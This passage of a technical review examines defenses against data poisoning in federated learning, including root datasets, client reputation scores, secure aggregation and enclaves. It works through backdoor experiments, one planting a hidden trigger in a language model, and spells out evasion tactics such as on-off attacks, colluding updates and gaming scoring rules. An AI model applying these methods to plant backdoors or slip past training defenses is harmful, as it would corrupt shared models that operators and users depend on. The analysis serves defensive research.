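In one experiment, a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits was trained further on 500 poisoned images and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The network was then tested on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, although none of these digits had been poisoned in training. It classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000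 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase did not come simply from having more data.

The likely reason is that the poisoned images on their own are ambiguous. Every training image of a 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can learn that these digits now count as 7 and ignore the patch. Clean images of the same digits rule out that explanation, which leaves the patch. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

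1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean examples to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the unwanted behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

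A language-model experiment with these numbers of examples gave a similar result, and a reader could not have seen the poison in that case either. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers that a model wrote in reply to a user called Michael, while under instructions to answer in German. None contained a German word. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

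Poisoned root data could pass a test in isolation for the same reason, if the server also trains the shared model on them and the clients' clean examples provide the contrast. This risk applies more to BR-DRAG than to FLTrust, which keeps the reference out of the shared model. The risk also depends on the size of the root dataset, since the language model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, more than FLTrust's whole default root dataset but only a sixth of BR-DRAG's. With or without the clean data, the network trained on the digit poison almost always classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7. A tester who knew about the patch would therefore have found the backdoor by trying it on those digits, but a server checking its root data usually does not know what trigger to look for.

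## Experiments in which attackers manage their reputation

To corrupt a root dataset, an attacker has to get at the server's examples. A reputation is easier to corrupt, because the client produces the record itself and only has to behave well for a while. Attackers can exploit this in five main ways:

- They can build a good record and then attack.
- They can alternate between harmful and honest rounds, which is the on-off attack.
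- They can attack in every round but keep each update just inside the limits of the server's test.
- They can abandon a bad record and return under a new name, a tactic known as whitewashing.
- Where clients rate one another, they can give honest clients bad ratings.

Strategies for manipulating reputation are older than federated learning. Researchers studied them in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, where a seller could earn praise for many cheap sales before cheating on an expensive one, and a user with bad ratings could open a new account.

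### One harmful round in ten

The rule R(new) = 0.9 × R(old) + 0.1 × s shows how well alternation can work. Suppose the server detects every attack, which is the best case for the defense, and gives a mark s of 0 for a harmful round and 1 for an honest one. A client attacks in every tenth round. If its score just before an attack is H, the attack lowers it to 0.9H. Each honest round then closes a tenth of the gap between the score and 1, so after nine of them 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, of the gap remains. The cycle repeats exactly when

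H = 1 − 0.387 × (1 − 0.9H),

which gives H = 0.94. The score therefore moves between 0.85 just after an attack and 0.94 just before the next. A server that excludes clients below 0.8 never catches this one. The client could even attack in every seventh round, since its score would then fall no lower than 0.81.

Weighting updates by reputation hardly helps against an attacker that waits between attacks, because its score is highest when it attacks. Over 100 rounds, its ten harmful updates have a combined weight equal to 9.5 full-weight updates. A client that attacks in every round gets only three harmful updates accepted before its score falls below 0.8, and their combined weight is 2.7, less than a third as much.

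The damage from ten updates depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to lower general accuracy, the honest rounds in between can repair much of the harm. A backdoor may need only one round, as in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

The same cut-off would exclude an honest client whose unusual data make it look suspicious in 30% of its rounds, because its score settles around 0.7.

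### What a harsher penalty costs

The server can punish bad rounds more severely. The table compares three penalties for the attacker above and for an honest client that the server misjudges every twentieth round. The server ignores updates from any client whose score is below 0.8 but keeps marking them, so the client's score can recover.

| Effect of a bad round | Attacker's score | Honest client's score | Rounds in 20 when the server ignores the honest client |
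|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of 0 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0 |
| Mark of −1 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 2 |
| Score halved | 0.38 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.93 | 10 |

With a mark of −1, the server ignores the attacker for five rounds after each attack. The attacker behaves honestly in those rounds, so the server discards five honest updates. By the next attack, the attacker's score is back at 0.88, and the server does not block the harmful update.

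Halving the score blocks the attacks from the third one onwards. But an attacker that knows the rule can wait two rounds longer and attack every twelfth round instead. A single misjudgement also sets the honest client back ten rounds.

Permanently excluding a client after one bad mark would limit each identity to one detected attack. But if the server's test wrongly flags an honest client in 5% of rounds, this rule would exclude 92% of honest clients within 50 rounds. The server needs a better test rather than a different penalty, because an attacker caught in one round out of ten has the same marks as an honest client misjudged equally often.

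### Attackers that follow a script

Most designers have tested their systems against attackers whose behaviour does not depend on the defense. Awan and colleagues report that CONTRA, which lowers the reputation of clients with suspiciously similar updates, reduces the success of attacks by 70% compared with FoolsGold. The absolute change is small. Averaged over three datasets, with 5% to 50% of clients malicious, label flipping succeeded on 3.2% of the targeted examples under FoolsGold and 0.9% under CONTRA. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 80.8%. The attackers in these tests did not alternate between harmful and honest rounds.

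Awan and colleagues also describe a way to evade CONTRA and leave it to future work. Two attackers that both want to push the model by (2, 0) could send (2, 3) and (2, −3). The cosine between these updates is −0.38, so the attackers look unrelated, but their updates still sum to (4, 0). If each attacker always used the same offset, (0, 3) for one and (0, −3) for the other, the update histories that CONTRA stores would look unrelated too.

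*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, which presents a January 2026 design for detecting intrusions in industrial networks, tests a limited change in attackers' behaviour. Ten of 50 clients began to reverse their updates in round 10, and the server identified them within 15 to 20 rounds. The system marks each update by its cosine similarity to a trimmed mean of all updates, and halves the mark if the update is unusually long or short. A reversed update can therefore get a mark close to −1. Five such marks lower a client's reputation score from 1 to below 0.3, whereas it would take 12 marks of 0 to do the same.

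Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates for a while and regained part of their reputation. The study attributes the slowness of this recovery to the factor of 0.9, but the selection rule probably matters more. The 14 clients with the highest scores take part in every round, and the server fills six more places at random from the other 36. A client with a low score therefore takes part in about one round in six, which gives it about two chances in ten rounds to improve its score. The results also call for some caution because clients in this system mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum, which is hard to reconcile with scoring each update.

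In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) measured more directly how long a change of behaviour takes to show. In their design, clients pass updates on for one another so that the server does not know who produced them, and randomly chosen clients keep the scores. A good update adds 0.005 to its producer's score and 0.005 to that of the first client that passes it on, while a bad update subtracts 0.01 from its producer's score. Scores start at 0 and stay between 0 and 1.

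One experiment simulated 100 clients for 500 rounds. In round 100, a client that had always been honest began to send bad updates 80% of the time. Its score settled at the level of the other bad clients only around round 260, by which time it would have sent about 128 bad updates. This delay roughly matches the rewards and penalties, which lower the client's score by an average of 0.007 per round and so would take it from 1 to 0 in 143 rounds. A bad client that became honest in round 100 reached the level of the good clients only around round 360.

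In another simulation, each client had its own random probability of sending a good update, and the final scores closely matched these probabilities (correlation 0.977). This accuracy also helps an on-off attacker, because a client that is harmful in one round out of ten would score about as well as any client that is good 90% of the time. The server examines every update that comes through a client with a score of at least 0.5, so reputation would not keep this attacker's updates out, and the server would have to recognise the harmful ones by other means. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of a trained model, so the damage from such an attack is unknown.

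### When malicious clients keep their rewards

Some systems also pay clients according to their record, which gives attackers another reason to manage it. Wang and Zhao (2025) simulated such a system in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, with 85 honest participants and 15 malicious ones who changed tactics on a fixed schedule.

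1. In the first five rounds, they exaggerated their contributions.
2. Until round 30, they contributed nothing.
3. Until round 60, they switched at random between exaggerating and contributing nothing.
4. In the last 30 rounds, they again contributed nothing.

The system flags contributions that are persistently low and erratic, or that change suddenly, so it does not detect steady exaggeration. In the early rounds, malicious participants earned more on average than honest ones, and their reputations rose just as fast. By the eighth round, the system had detected 12 of the 15 malicious participants. Some later regained reputation during the random phase.

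Over all 90 rounds, the honest group earned 8.38 times as much as the malicious group, but it was also much larger, so each malicious participant still earned about two-thirds as much as an honest one. Attackers that had continued to exaggerate might have earned more. Wang and Zhao represented contributions with random numbers and did not train a model in this simulation, so it tests the payment rule but not whether a real server could measure contributions well enough to apply it.

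The August 2026 study *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* reports another apparent failure, this time of AutoDFL, a defense that scores updates by their effect on the model's performance. It states that malicious clients reached reputations of up to about 0.85 when clients had different data, but its table of final scores gives them at most 0.42, compared with about 0.77 for honest clients. The lower figure is more plausible because malicious clients ended at only 0.76 under DeepSight, a defense that detected no attackers in these tests. The 0.85 score is therefore unlikely to come from the same settings.

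An attacker score of 0.42 is still a failure if the server weights updates by reputation, because attackers would keep more than half as much weight as honest clients. On one image dataset, AutoDFL detected only 49% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 29% of honest ones. The study's simulated reputations are for attackers that ignore their own scores.

The same study also trained models to test the first strategy on the list, building a good record before attacking. Six of 20 clients started a backdoor attack in round 0, 30 or 60. A good record did not help them, since the three defenses in this test flagged at least 98% of the malicious clients regardless of when the attack began, and the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10%. One of the three defenses was the study's own method without its reputation scores. It did practically as well as the full version, so the protection came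 from the filter that the server applies in each round.

Honest clients were wrongly flagged more often when the attack started later. Under a variant of Krum that keeps 13 of the 20 updates, the share rose from 7% to 26%. The study suggests that late attackers have more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that this rule rejects seven clients every round, and all seven are behaving honestly until the attack starts.

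### New names and false ratings

Whitewashing helps an attacker when new clients start with a good score. Under the exponential average with a starting score of 1 and a cut-off of 0.8, each new name lets the attacker send three more harmful updates. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues start clients at 0, which is also the lowest possible score, so an attacker cannot raise its score by changing its name. They argue that this makes whitewashing unattractive, but they did not simulate clients that return under new names.

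An honest client that joins an established system is at the same disadvantage as the reformed client, which needed about 260 rounds to catch up. Until it catches up, the server discards up to half of the updates from that client without examining them.

Wang and Zhao require each participant to pay a deposit and have its identity verified, which would make it expensive to take a new name. Their simulation has a fixed set of 100 participants, so it does not test this protection either.

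False ratings are a risk wherever a client's reputation depends on reports from other clients. In the system for hospitals by Seidi and colleagues, one exaggerated report can outweigh several honest ones, so a malicious centre could lower an honest centre's score as easily as it could raise a harmful one's.

The design by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues partly protects against this. At least three randomly chosen clients keep each client's score, and the majority decides. With three score-keepers per client, colluding attackers control the majority for 2.8% of clients if 10% of all clients are malicious, and for 35% if 40% are. The scores are therefore reliable only if most clients are honest, which is the assumption that reputation was meant to replace. The simulations varied the quality of the updates but not the honesty of the score-keepers.

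### Attackers that respond to the defense

Sharma and colleagues tested FLAIR against attackers that knew how it works. FLAIR penalises clients whose flip-score (how strongly an update reverses the model's last change) is unusually high or low, and the attackers knew the cut-offs from the previous round. If a harmful update's flip-score exceeded the upper cut-off, they restored the update's least important parameters to honest values, 5% at a time, until the score was within the limit. In one version, they also knew their own reputations and divided the attack among themselves accordingly.

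On handwritten digits, FLAIR still reached about 90% accuracy against this last version with 20% of clients malicious, compared with 92.45% for plain averaging without an attack. Sharma and colleagues explain that the attack weakened as it became less visible, and that the cut-offs moved between rounds, so some updates designed for the old limits fell outside the new ones. This is evidence that the third strategy, staying just inside the server's limits, works poorly against FLAIR.

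FLAIR's main result, that it withstands up to 45% malicious clients, comes from a weaker test. The test used the standard Trim attack on digits and gave the server the number of attackers. FLAIR penalises twice that number of clients in every round, so with 45 attackers among 100 clients it penalises 90. These penalties also reduce the weight of honest clients. In the tests with 20% malicious clients, a quarter of the honest ones had practically no weight under the Trim attack, as did 37% under the Krum attack.

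The attackers in all these tests did harm in every round, but FLAIR's formula suggests that an attacker could be much more effective if it built up its reputation first. With 100 clients and an expected maximum of 20 attackers, the server multiplies each client's reputation score by 0.99 in every round, then subtracts 0.6 for the 40 clients with extreme flip-scores and adds 0.4 for the other 60. Sharma and colleagues chose these numbers so that a client penalised at random would keep an average score of around 0. Their attacker sees the honest updates, so it could copy one with a middling flip-score in every round and never be penalised. After 100 rounds its reputation score would be about 25.

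FLAIR makes a client's weight proportional to e raised to its score. An attacker with 25 points, against an average of 0, would have almost all the weight and could then attack for roughly 20 rounds before its share fell to about half. This calculation assumes that FLAIR penalizes honest clients at random. If some honest clients also had consistently middling flip-scores, they would build up high scores and share the weight. FLAIR's convergence proof does not cover an attacker with a high score, because it assumes that malicious clients' scores keep falling and honest clients' scores keep rising.

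The January 2026 system has a similar weakness. It marks each update by its cosine with the trimmed mean, and its honest clients scored above 0.85. An attacker whose updates always have a cosine of 0.85 would settle at a score of 0.85, hardly different from an honest client's. Such an update can have 53% of its length in a direction the attacker chooses. The server shortens only updates that exceed twice the median length, so the harmful part can be slightly longer than a typical honest update. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* acknowledges that attackers who know the test could design such updates, but its experiments do not include them.

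In *Learning to evade*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) design an attacker that plans when to attack. The attacker does not know how the server calculates trust, and decides in each round whether to send a harmful update or an honest one. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of decisions by someone who cannot see the full state of the system. The hidden part is the level of trust the server assigns to each malicious client.

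The attacker chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. In outline, such a search works as follows:

1. It starts from an estimate of the current situation.
2. It simulates many possible sequences of harmful and honest rounds.
3. It scores each sequence, in this case by the damage done and the risk of detection.
4. It takes the first action of the most promising sequence, observes what happens and searches again.

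The on-off calculation shows why an attacker benefits from planning ahead. With a cut-off of 0.8 and permanent exclusion, an attacker that considers only the current round gets in three harmful updates. One that plans for 100 rounds can get in 14 by attacking every seventh round, and can use up its remaining reputation on further attacks in the final rounds, when exclusion no longer matters. An attacker can find such a schedule by search without knowing the reputation formula, as long as it can estimate how the server reacts.

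Liu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 20% of clients malicious. The server used MAB-RFL, a reputation defense that learns from past rounds which clients to select. The model's accuracy fell to 26.64%. The defense appeared to work against two other attacks, with accuracy of 92.71% under one with a fixed strategy and 89.82% under an earlier adaptive one. The experiment covers one defense and one easy task, so it does not show how FLAIR or CONTRA would perform. But because accuracy differed by 63 points between the two adaptive attacks, a good result against one adaptive attacker, such as FLAIR's, is weak evidence that a defense would withstand an attacker that also plans when to strike.

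## How reference data and client records are obtained and checked in practice

Cao and colleagues say that Google already uses a root dataset, and that its employees created it for next-word prediction by typing on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They cite *Federated Learning*, a 2017 blog post by McMahan and Ramage, which mentions neither typing by employees nor any dataset for judging clients. The post announces a test of search suggestions in Gboard and explains that the server needs only the average of the phones' updates.

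### What deployed systems do

Google's later papers describe text held on its servers, but for other purposes. For *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), Google logged short phrases from Gboard users who had agreed to share them, and trained a separate model on these phrases for comparison. The federated model started from random parameters. The server combined the phones' updates by Federated Averaging and discarded each update immediately after adding it to the total. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes engineers using substitute data, such as Wikipedia text, to choose training settings and sometimes to pre-train a model. Employees may have typed test sentences too, but none of these documents describes a server that scores phones against them.

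Google relies on other protections. Phones take part anonymously, and the system uses Android's remote attestation to check that each one is a genuine device running genuine software. Engineers also compare a new model with the old one in live trials before releasing it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, in which Google measured typing speed and how often people changed the suggested words. Such a trial would reveal that a model had become worse in general, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a rare phrase activates.

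There seems to be no public record of a production system that trains on clients' private data and weights clients by root data or reputation. Some operators may do this but keep it secret. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) points out that there are many defenses and little guidance on which one suits which system, so operators may also find it hard to choose.

Both methods are in documented use in a neighbouring field, where strangers train a language model together on public text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays participants for useful updates. In each round, a server called a validator does the following:

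1. It picks five participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on a random sample of the training text, much as Zeno does.
2. It ranks the five and revises their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in games. The raw loss scores varied too much between rounds to be useful on their own.
3. It tests whether each update helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's update.
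4. It multiplies each rating by a running average of the results of the copying test. The 15 participants with the highest scores get equal weight, and the rest get none.

Anyone can join under any name, so Gauntlet uses payments to discourage people from using multiple identities. Each participant's payment grows with the square of the gap between their score and the lowest score. One participant ten points above the lowest score earns 100 shares, while ten participants each one point above it earn ten shares in total.

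The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on a conventional computing cluster.

Loss scores and ratings can therefore work at large scale with open participation. But Gauntlet avoids two of the main difficulties of federated learning. The training text is public, so its validator can sample the same data participants train on, and participants publish their updates, so the validator can inspect each one. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail to detect a malicious update, or may include one before the sender's rating falls.

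### Where root data could come from

A server whose clients have private data must get its examples in some other way. Each possible source has its own weaknesses.

| Source | Who could corrupt it | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An insider, or someone who controls a staff member's device | People whose language or habits differ from those of the staff |
| Data kept from earlier training | Anyone who could alter the original training set | Whatever has changed since |
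| Public data | Anyone who can publish or edit at the source | Private and informal material |
| Consenting clients | A malicious client that volunteers | People who decline to share |
| Synthetic data | Anyone who can alter the generator or the records it copies | Whatever those records lack |

Reference data from the operator's staff are the easiest to protect because the operator knows who produced every example, which is why Cao and colleagues recommend them. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such data differ from clients' data.

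Google's keyboard study gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by training on data from consenting users. It compared a model trained on those users' logs with one trained on phones through federated learning. The logs contained about 7.5 billion sentences from American users, but only short phrases typed in Google's own apps. Web input made up 35% of the logs and 5% of the text on phones, while social media apps made up 16% of the text on phones and did not appear as a category in the logs. On the logs, both models predicted the next word correctly about 16.5% of the time. On the phones' own text, the model trained on logs scored 15.0% and the federated one 15.8%. The loss was therefore small in this case, although the average could hide a larger loss for some groups. An attacker could also volunteer data, adding poisoned examples to the root dataset and sending malicious updates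 to match them.

Public data can be a poorer match for clients' data. Google once used web pages with labelled entities to train a feature that selects names and addresses in text. According to *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (2021), the entities on these pages were more neatly formatted than what people type, and the text around them was random. Google switched from this data to federated training on real interactions.

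An operator that trains a model centrally before the federated stage can keep some of its training data as reference data, as in *Federated Art Chase*. The 1,000 root images were a random sample of ordinary drawings, whereas the clients held drawings on which the first model had performed poorly. No honest client scored zero, so retained data can work even when the clients' data are harder. However, all the drawings came from the same collection, and a real operator's old data may differ from its clients' data in more ways.

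### Whether server-held data defeat the purpose

Mouri and colleagues found FLTrust the strongest defense they tested, but they object that it violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should not store any client data. However, root data need not come from clients, since paid staff could type a hundred sentences without exposing any user's messages.

This reply answers the privacy objection, though it makes it harder to keep the root data representative. But FLTrust only needs the root data to roughly match the clients' data, so data from staff or public sources may be close enough.

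The principle is also changing. Daly and colleagues define federated learning by clients' control over their data and over which computations can use it, rather than by where the data is stored. In Google's current system, phones upload encrypted training examples to its servers. Under this definition, consenting clients could supply root data as long as they knew how the server would use their examples and could withdraw them.

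### Why secure aggregation blocks scoring

Under secure aggregation, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose two honest clients send 4 each and an attacker sends −2. The server can recover only the total, 6. Three honest clients sending 2 each would produce the same total, so the server cannot detect that one client's update had the opposite sign.

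When individual updates are hidden, the server cannot calculate trust scores or most reputation scores. *CQSA* (2026) also notes that hiding these updates limits a server's ability to detect malicious clients.

The server could score groups of clients instead. In the design by Bonawitz and colleagues, secure aggregation covers at most a few hundred phones at a time, and the server sees each group's total before adding the totals together. It could compare each total with a reference update, but a low score would count against every client in the group. If 1% of phones are malicious and groups have 100 members, about 63% of groups contain at least one attacker.

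Without secure aggregation, a server that inspects updates to catch attackers can also read what honest users type. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that someone who can read updates for Gboard's next-word model can recover the typed words with high accuracy and often reconstruct whole sentences. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

### Scoring updates that the server cannot read

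Cryptography can make it possible to compute the scores without revealing the updates. The usual tool is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces held by different parties. For example, 3 can be split into 10 and −7, and 4 into −2 and 6. If each party adds its own pieces, they get 8 and −1, which add up to the correct total of 7. Multiplication is harder because multiplying the pieces gives −20 and −42, which do not add up to 12, so the parties have to exchange further messages. A cosine requires many multiplications, so trust scores take much more work to compute than a plain total.

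*RFLPA* (2024) adapts FLTrust in this way.

1. The server sends its reference update to the clients. Each client rescales its own update to the same length and distributes pieces of it among the other clients.
2. The clients use the pieces to compute parts of each update's length and of its cosine with the reference.
3. The server combines these parts. It checks that each client really did rescale its update, then calculates the trust scores.
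4. The clients weight and add their pieces, and the server reconstructs only the weighted total.

The server learns each client's score but not its update, so it could also keep a reputation for each client if clients have stable identities. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) also computes trust scores on shared pieces and makes the reference update public. Its form of secret sharing can compute only polynomials, so the scheme uses a polynomial in place of FLTrust's rule that negative scores become zero.

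*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) removes the server. The participants choose a random committee, which combines the updates without seeing them. This protects clients from a dishonest server, but most committee members must be honest. If 40% of a large population is malicious, a random committee of 51 has a malicious majority about 7% of the time. Reducing that risk requires a larger committee or a smaller share of attackers. The method therefore brings back the honest-majority assumption that FLTrust was designed to avoid, but applies it to the participants who combine the updates rather than those who supply them.

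The other approach uses enclaves, protected parts of a computer that run a program on data the owner cannot read and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. In 2023, when *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues) described Google's use of secure aggregation, Google already expected enclaves to become more important. In the system Daly and colleagues now describe, each phone encrypts its training examples and attaches a policy naming the exact programs allowed to process them. A separate set of enclaves holds the keys and gives them only to those programs, which Google must publish in a public log.

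Because the enclave computes the updates itself, a client can no longer send an arbitrary one, such as the −59 that took over a plain average. It can only falsify its data, and that restriction made the word-prediction backdoor by Bagdasaryan and colleagues much harder to plant.

A published program running inside the enclave could also compare each client's data with a root dataset and release only the finished model, but Google describes no such program. A reputation system would have little history to score, because each phone uploads its data once. One English-language training run used each phone's upload in at most three of 5,000 rounds.

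### Whether the root dataset may be public

Franzese and colleagues assume in their version of FLTrust that anyone can read the root dataset. This is a concern in theory because Zhao and Wan's guarantee fails once attackers know the server's examples. The risk depends on how the server uses those examples.

FLTrust computes a reference direction from the root dataset, so an attacker who has the same examples can compute roughly the same direction. Cao and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker this knowledge, and FLTrust withstood the attack, though the attack may have been weak. RFLPA sends the reference to every client, so keeping its root dataset secret would add little protection.

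A loss test on a small, fixed set is more vulnerable. If the server always uses the same 100 public images, an attacker can train an update that does well on those images and badly on others. Zeno's sample is safer because the server draws it after the updates arrive. Gauntlet's training text is public, but participants cannot prepare for a particular sample unless they can predict the draw.

Sharing the reference also creates a privacy risk. The server computes its reference update the same way clients compute theirs, so the attack by Suliman and Leith might recover words from it. If staff or volunteers typed the root data, every client that receives the reference could try to recover what they typed.

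Publishing the dataset does let outsiders look for missing groups and wrong labels. As a compromise, the server's operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset at the start and the examples themselves after the server has stopped using them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Outsiders could then confirm which examples the server had used, provided that the people in the data had agreed to publication. Nobody seems to have tried this with a root dataset.

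### What an assessor would need to establish

An assessor deciding whether to rely on one of these defenses would need evidence for up to five claims. The first three concern root data, the fourth applies to any scoring system, and the fifth applies only to reputation.

| Claim | Available evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The root data were clean when collected | Records of who produced and labelled each example | An insider, or a source that outsiders can edit |
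| Nobody has altered them since | A signed hash from the day of collection, checked whenever the server loads the data | Tampering before that day, or one person controlling both the data and the hash |
| They represent the clients now | Tests on clients' own data, and the scores of known honest clients | A group missing from the tests, or a change since the last one |
| Honest software computes the scores | Published code with proof from an enclave, or joint computation by several parties | A flaw in the enclave, or collusion between the parties |
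| Each record belongs to one stable client | Contracts and verified registration, or a deposit | Takeover of an honest client, or cheap new identities |

Even precise collection records may trace data only to unknown contributors. *Federated Art Chase* lists which drawings went into each dataset, so readers can confirm that the root images and the clients' images do not overlap. The records also show that about 80% of the images used to evaluate the federated models had been in the first model's training set. But the drawings came from an online game, and the records cannot show that every player drew honestly. Inspecting the images helps only a little, because annotators miss most subtly altered ones. Xiao and colleagues call their root dataset "vetted", but an assessor would need to know who vetted it and what they could have missed. The same question applies to the defense by Sameera K.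 M. and colleagues, which learns normal behaviour from opening rounds that it assumes are free of attackers. An operator could support that assumption by running those rounds on staff devices, but the defense would then learn what is normal for staff, which may differ from what is normal for other clients.

A hash proves that a file is unchanged, but the assessor must also know that the server used that file. In Google's enclave system, the published programs can load extra information at run time, and that information doesn't appear in the public log. If an operator loaded a root dataset this way, outsiders could verify the scoring formula but not the dataset's examples. The operator could fix this by writing the dataset's hash into the published program and having the program reject any other file.

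A server can test whether its root data still represent the clients by training a model on the root data, sending it to clients and collecting its average accuracy on their own data, as Google did with its two keyboard models. A growing gap in accuracy between this model and the federated one would suggest that the root data have become outdated. But the clients that respond may not be typical. In an earlier Google system, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese language model over 38 days. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none. Malicious clients can also report false results.

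For the software, an assessor has to rely on the enclave's manufacturer or on the parties that compute the scores jointly. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses. For example, an operator may learn something about the protected data by observing the enclave from outside.

Identity is easiest to establish among organisations. On phones, establishing it conflicts with privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues chose anonymous participation, which rules out checking who owns a device. Attestation makes fake phones harder to create, but it does not link a phone to its past behaviour. It also doesn't stop someone from buying many genuine phones and typing misleading text on them. Bonawitz and colleagues raise concerns about such phone farms, but their system does not address them.

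### Checks that an operator could run

Several people could each hold a separate root dataset, and the server could compare the reference updates computed from them. An attacker would then have to corrupt more than one dataset to go unnoticed. Cao and colleagues suggest a related design, in which parts of the root dataset have different levels of trust, but leave it to future work. There seems to be no published test of either idea.

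A simple calculation suggests that the comparison needs low-noise references. Suppose two clean datasets give the same reference, a vector of length 1, and poisoning one dataset adds a component of length 0.5 at a right angle to its reference. The cosine between the references falls from 1 to 0.89, which is easy to notice. If each reference also contains random noise of length 1 because the datasets are small, the cosine is about 0.50 without poison and 0.47 with it. Ordinary differences between datasets could hide a change that small. Comparing two datasets also doesn't show which one is wrong, and datasets from the same source may share the same gap.

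The server could also run some clients itself and have them send harmful updates, to measure how often its defense catches them. If the defense rejects all 60 planted updates of one kind, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such updates. Test clients that alternate between harmful and honest rounds would show how long a reputation system takes to react. If a planted update gets past the defense, the server must keep it out of the real model, for example by subtracting it from the total. This check also seems to be untested in federated learning, and it covers only attacks the operator thinks of.

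Refreshing the root data keeps them current, but each refresh gives attackers another chance to poison them. Before switching, the server could score the same client updates with the old and new datasets and investigate clients whose scores change sharply. Nobody seems to have tested a schedule for refreshing root data. Volunteers may withdraw their examples. FLTrust computes a new reference in every round, so a deleted example stops affecting scores immediately, although its effect on earlier rounds remains in the model. In Google's enclave system, the keys for clients' uploads expire after a set time, such as 30 days, and no program should be able to decrypt the uploads after that.

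Researchers have done more to track which honest clients lose influence. Sharma and colleagues counted the honest clients that FLTrust gave almost no weight, and *Federated Art Chase* recorded every client's trust score in every round. Both studies were simulations, so the researchers knew which clients were honest. A deployed system could use test clients with known data, such as staff or volunteers who speak a minority language, and report how often each group gets a trust score of zero. If one group gets zero much more often than the others, its data are probably missing from the root dataset.

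### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers data management more fully than client scoring. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes aggregation rules that exclude malicious updates, but warns that determined attackers can bypass them. In its 2025 security requirements for AI, the European standards body ETSI asks developers to document where their training data came from. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, calls for organisations to have a process for recording the origin of their data. 2025 guidance on AI data security from American and allied security agencies recommends hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering.

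An operator that followed all of this would have good evidence that nobody had altered its root data, and some evidence of where the data came from. None of these documents sets a test for whether root data represent the clients, or a limit on how many honest clients a defense may exclude.
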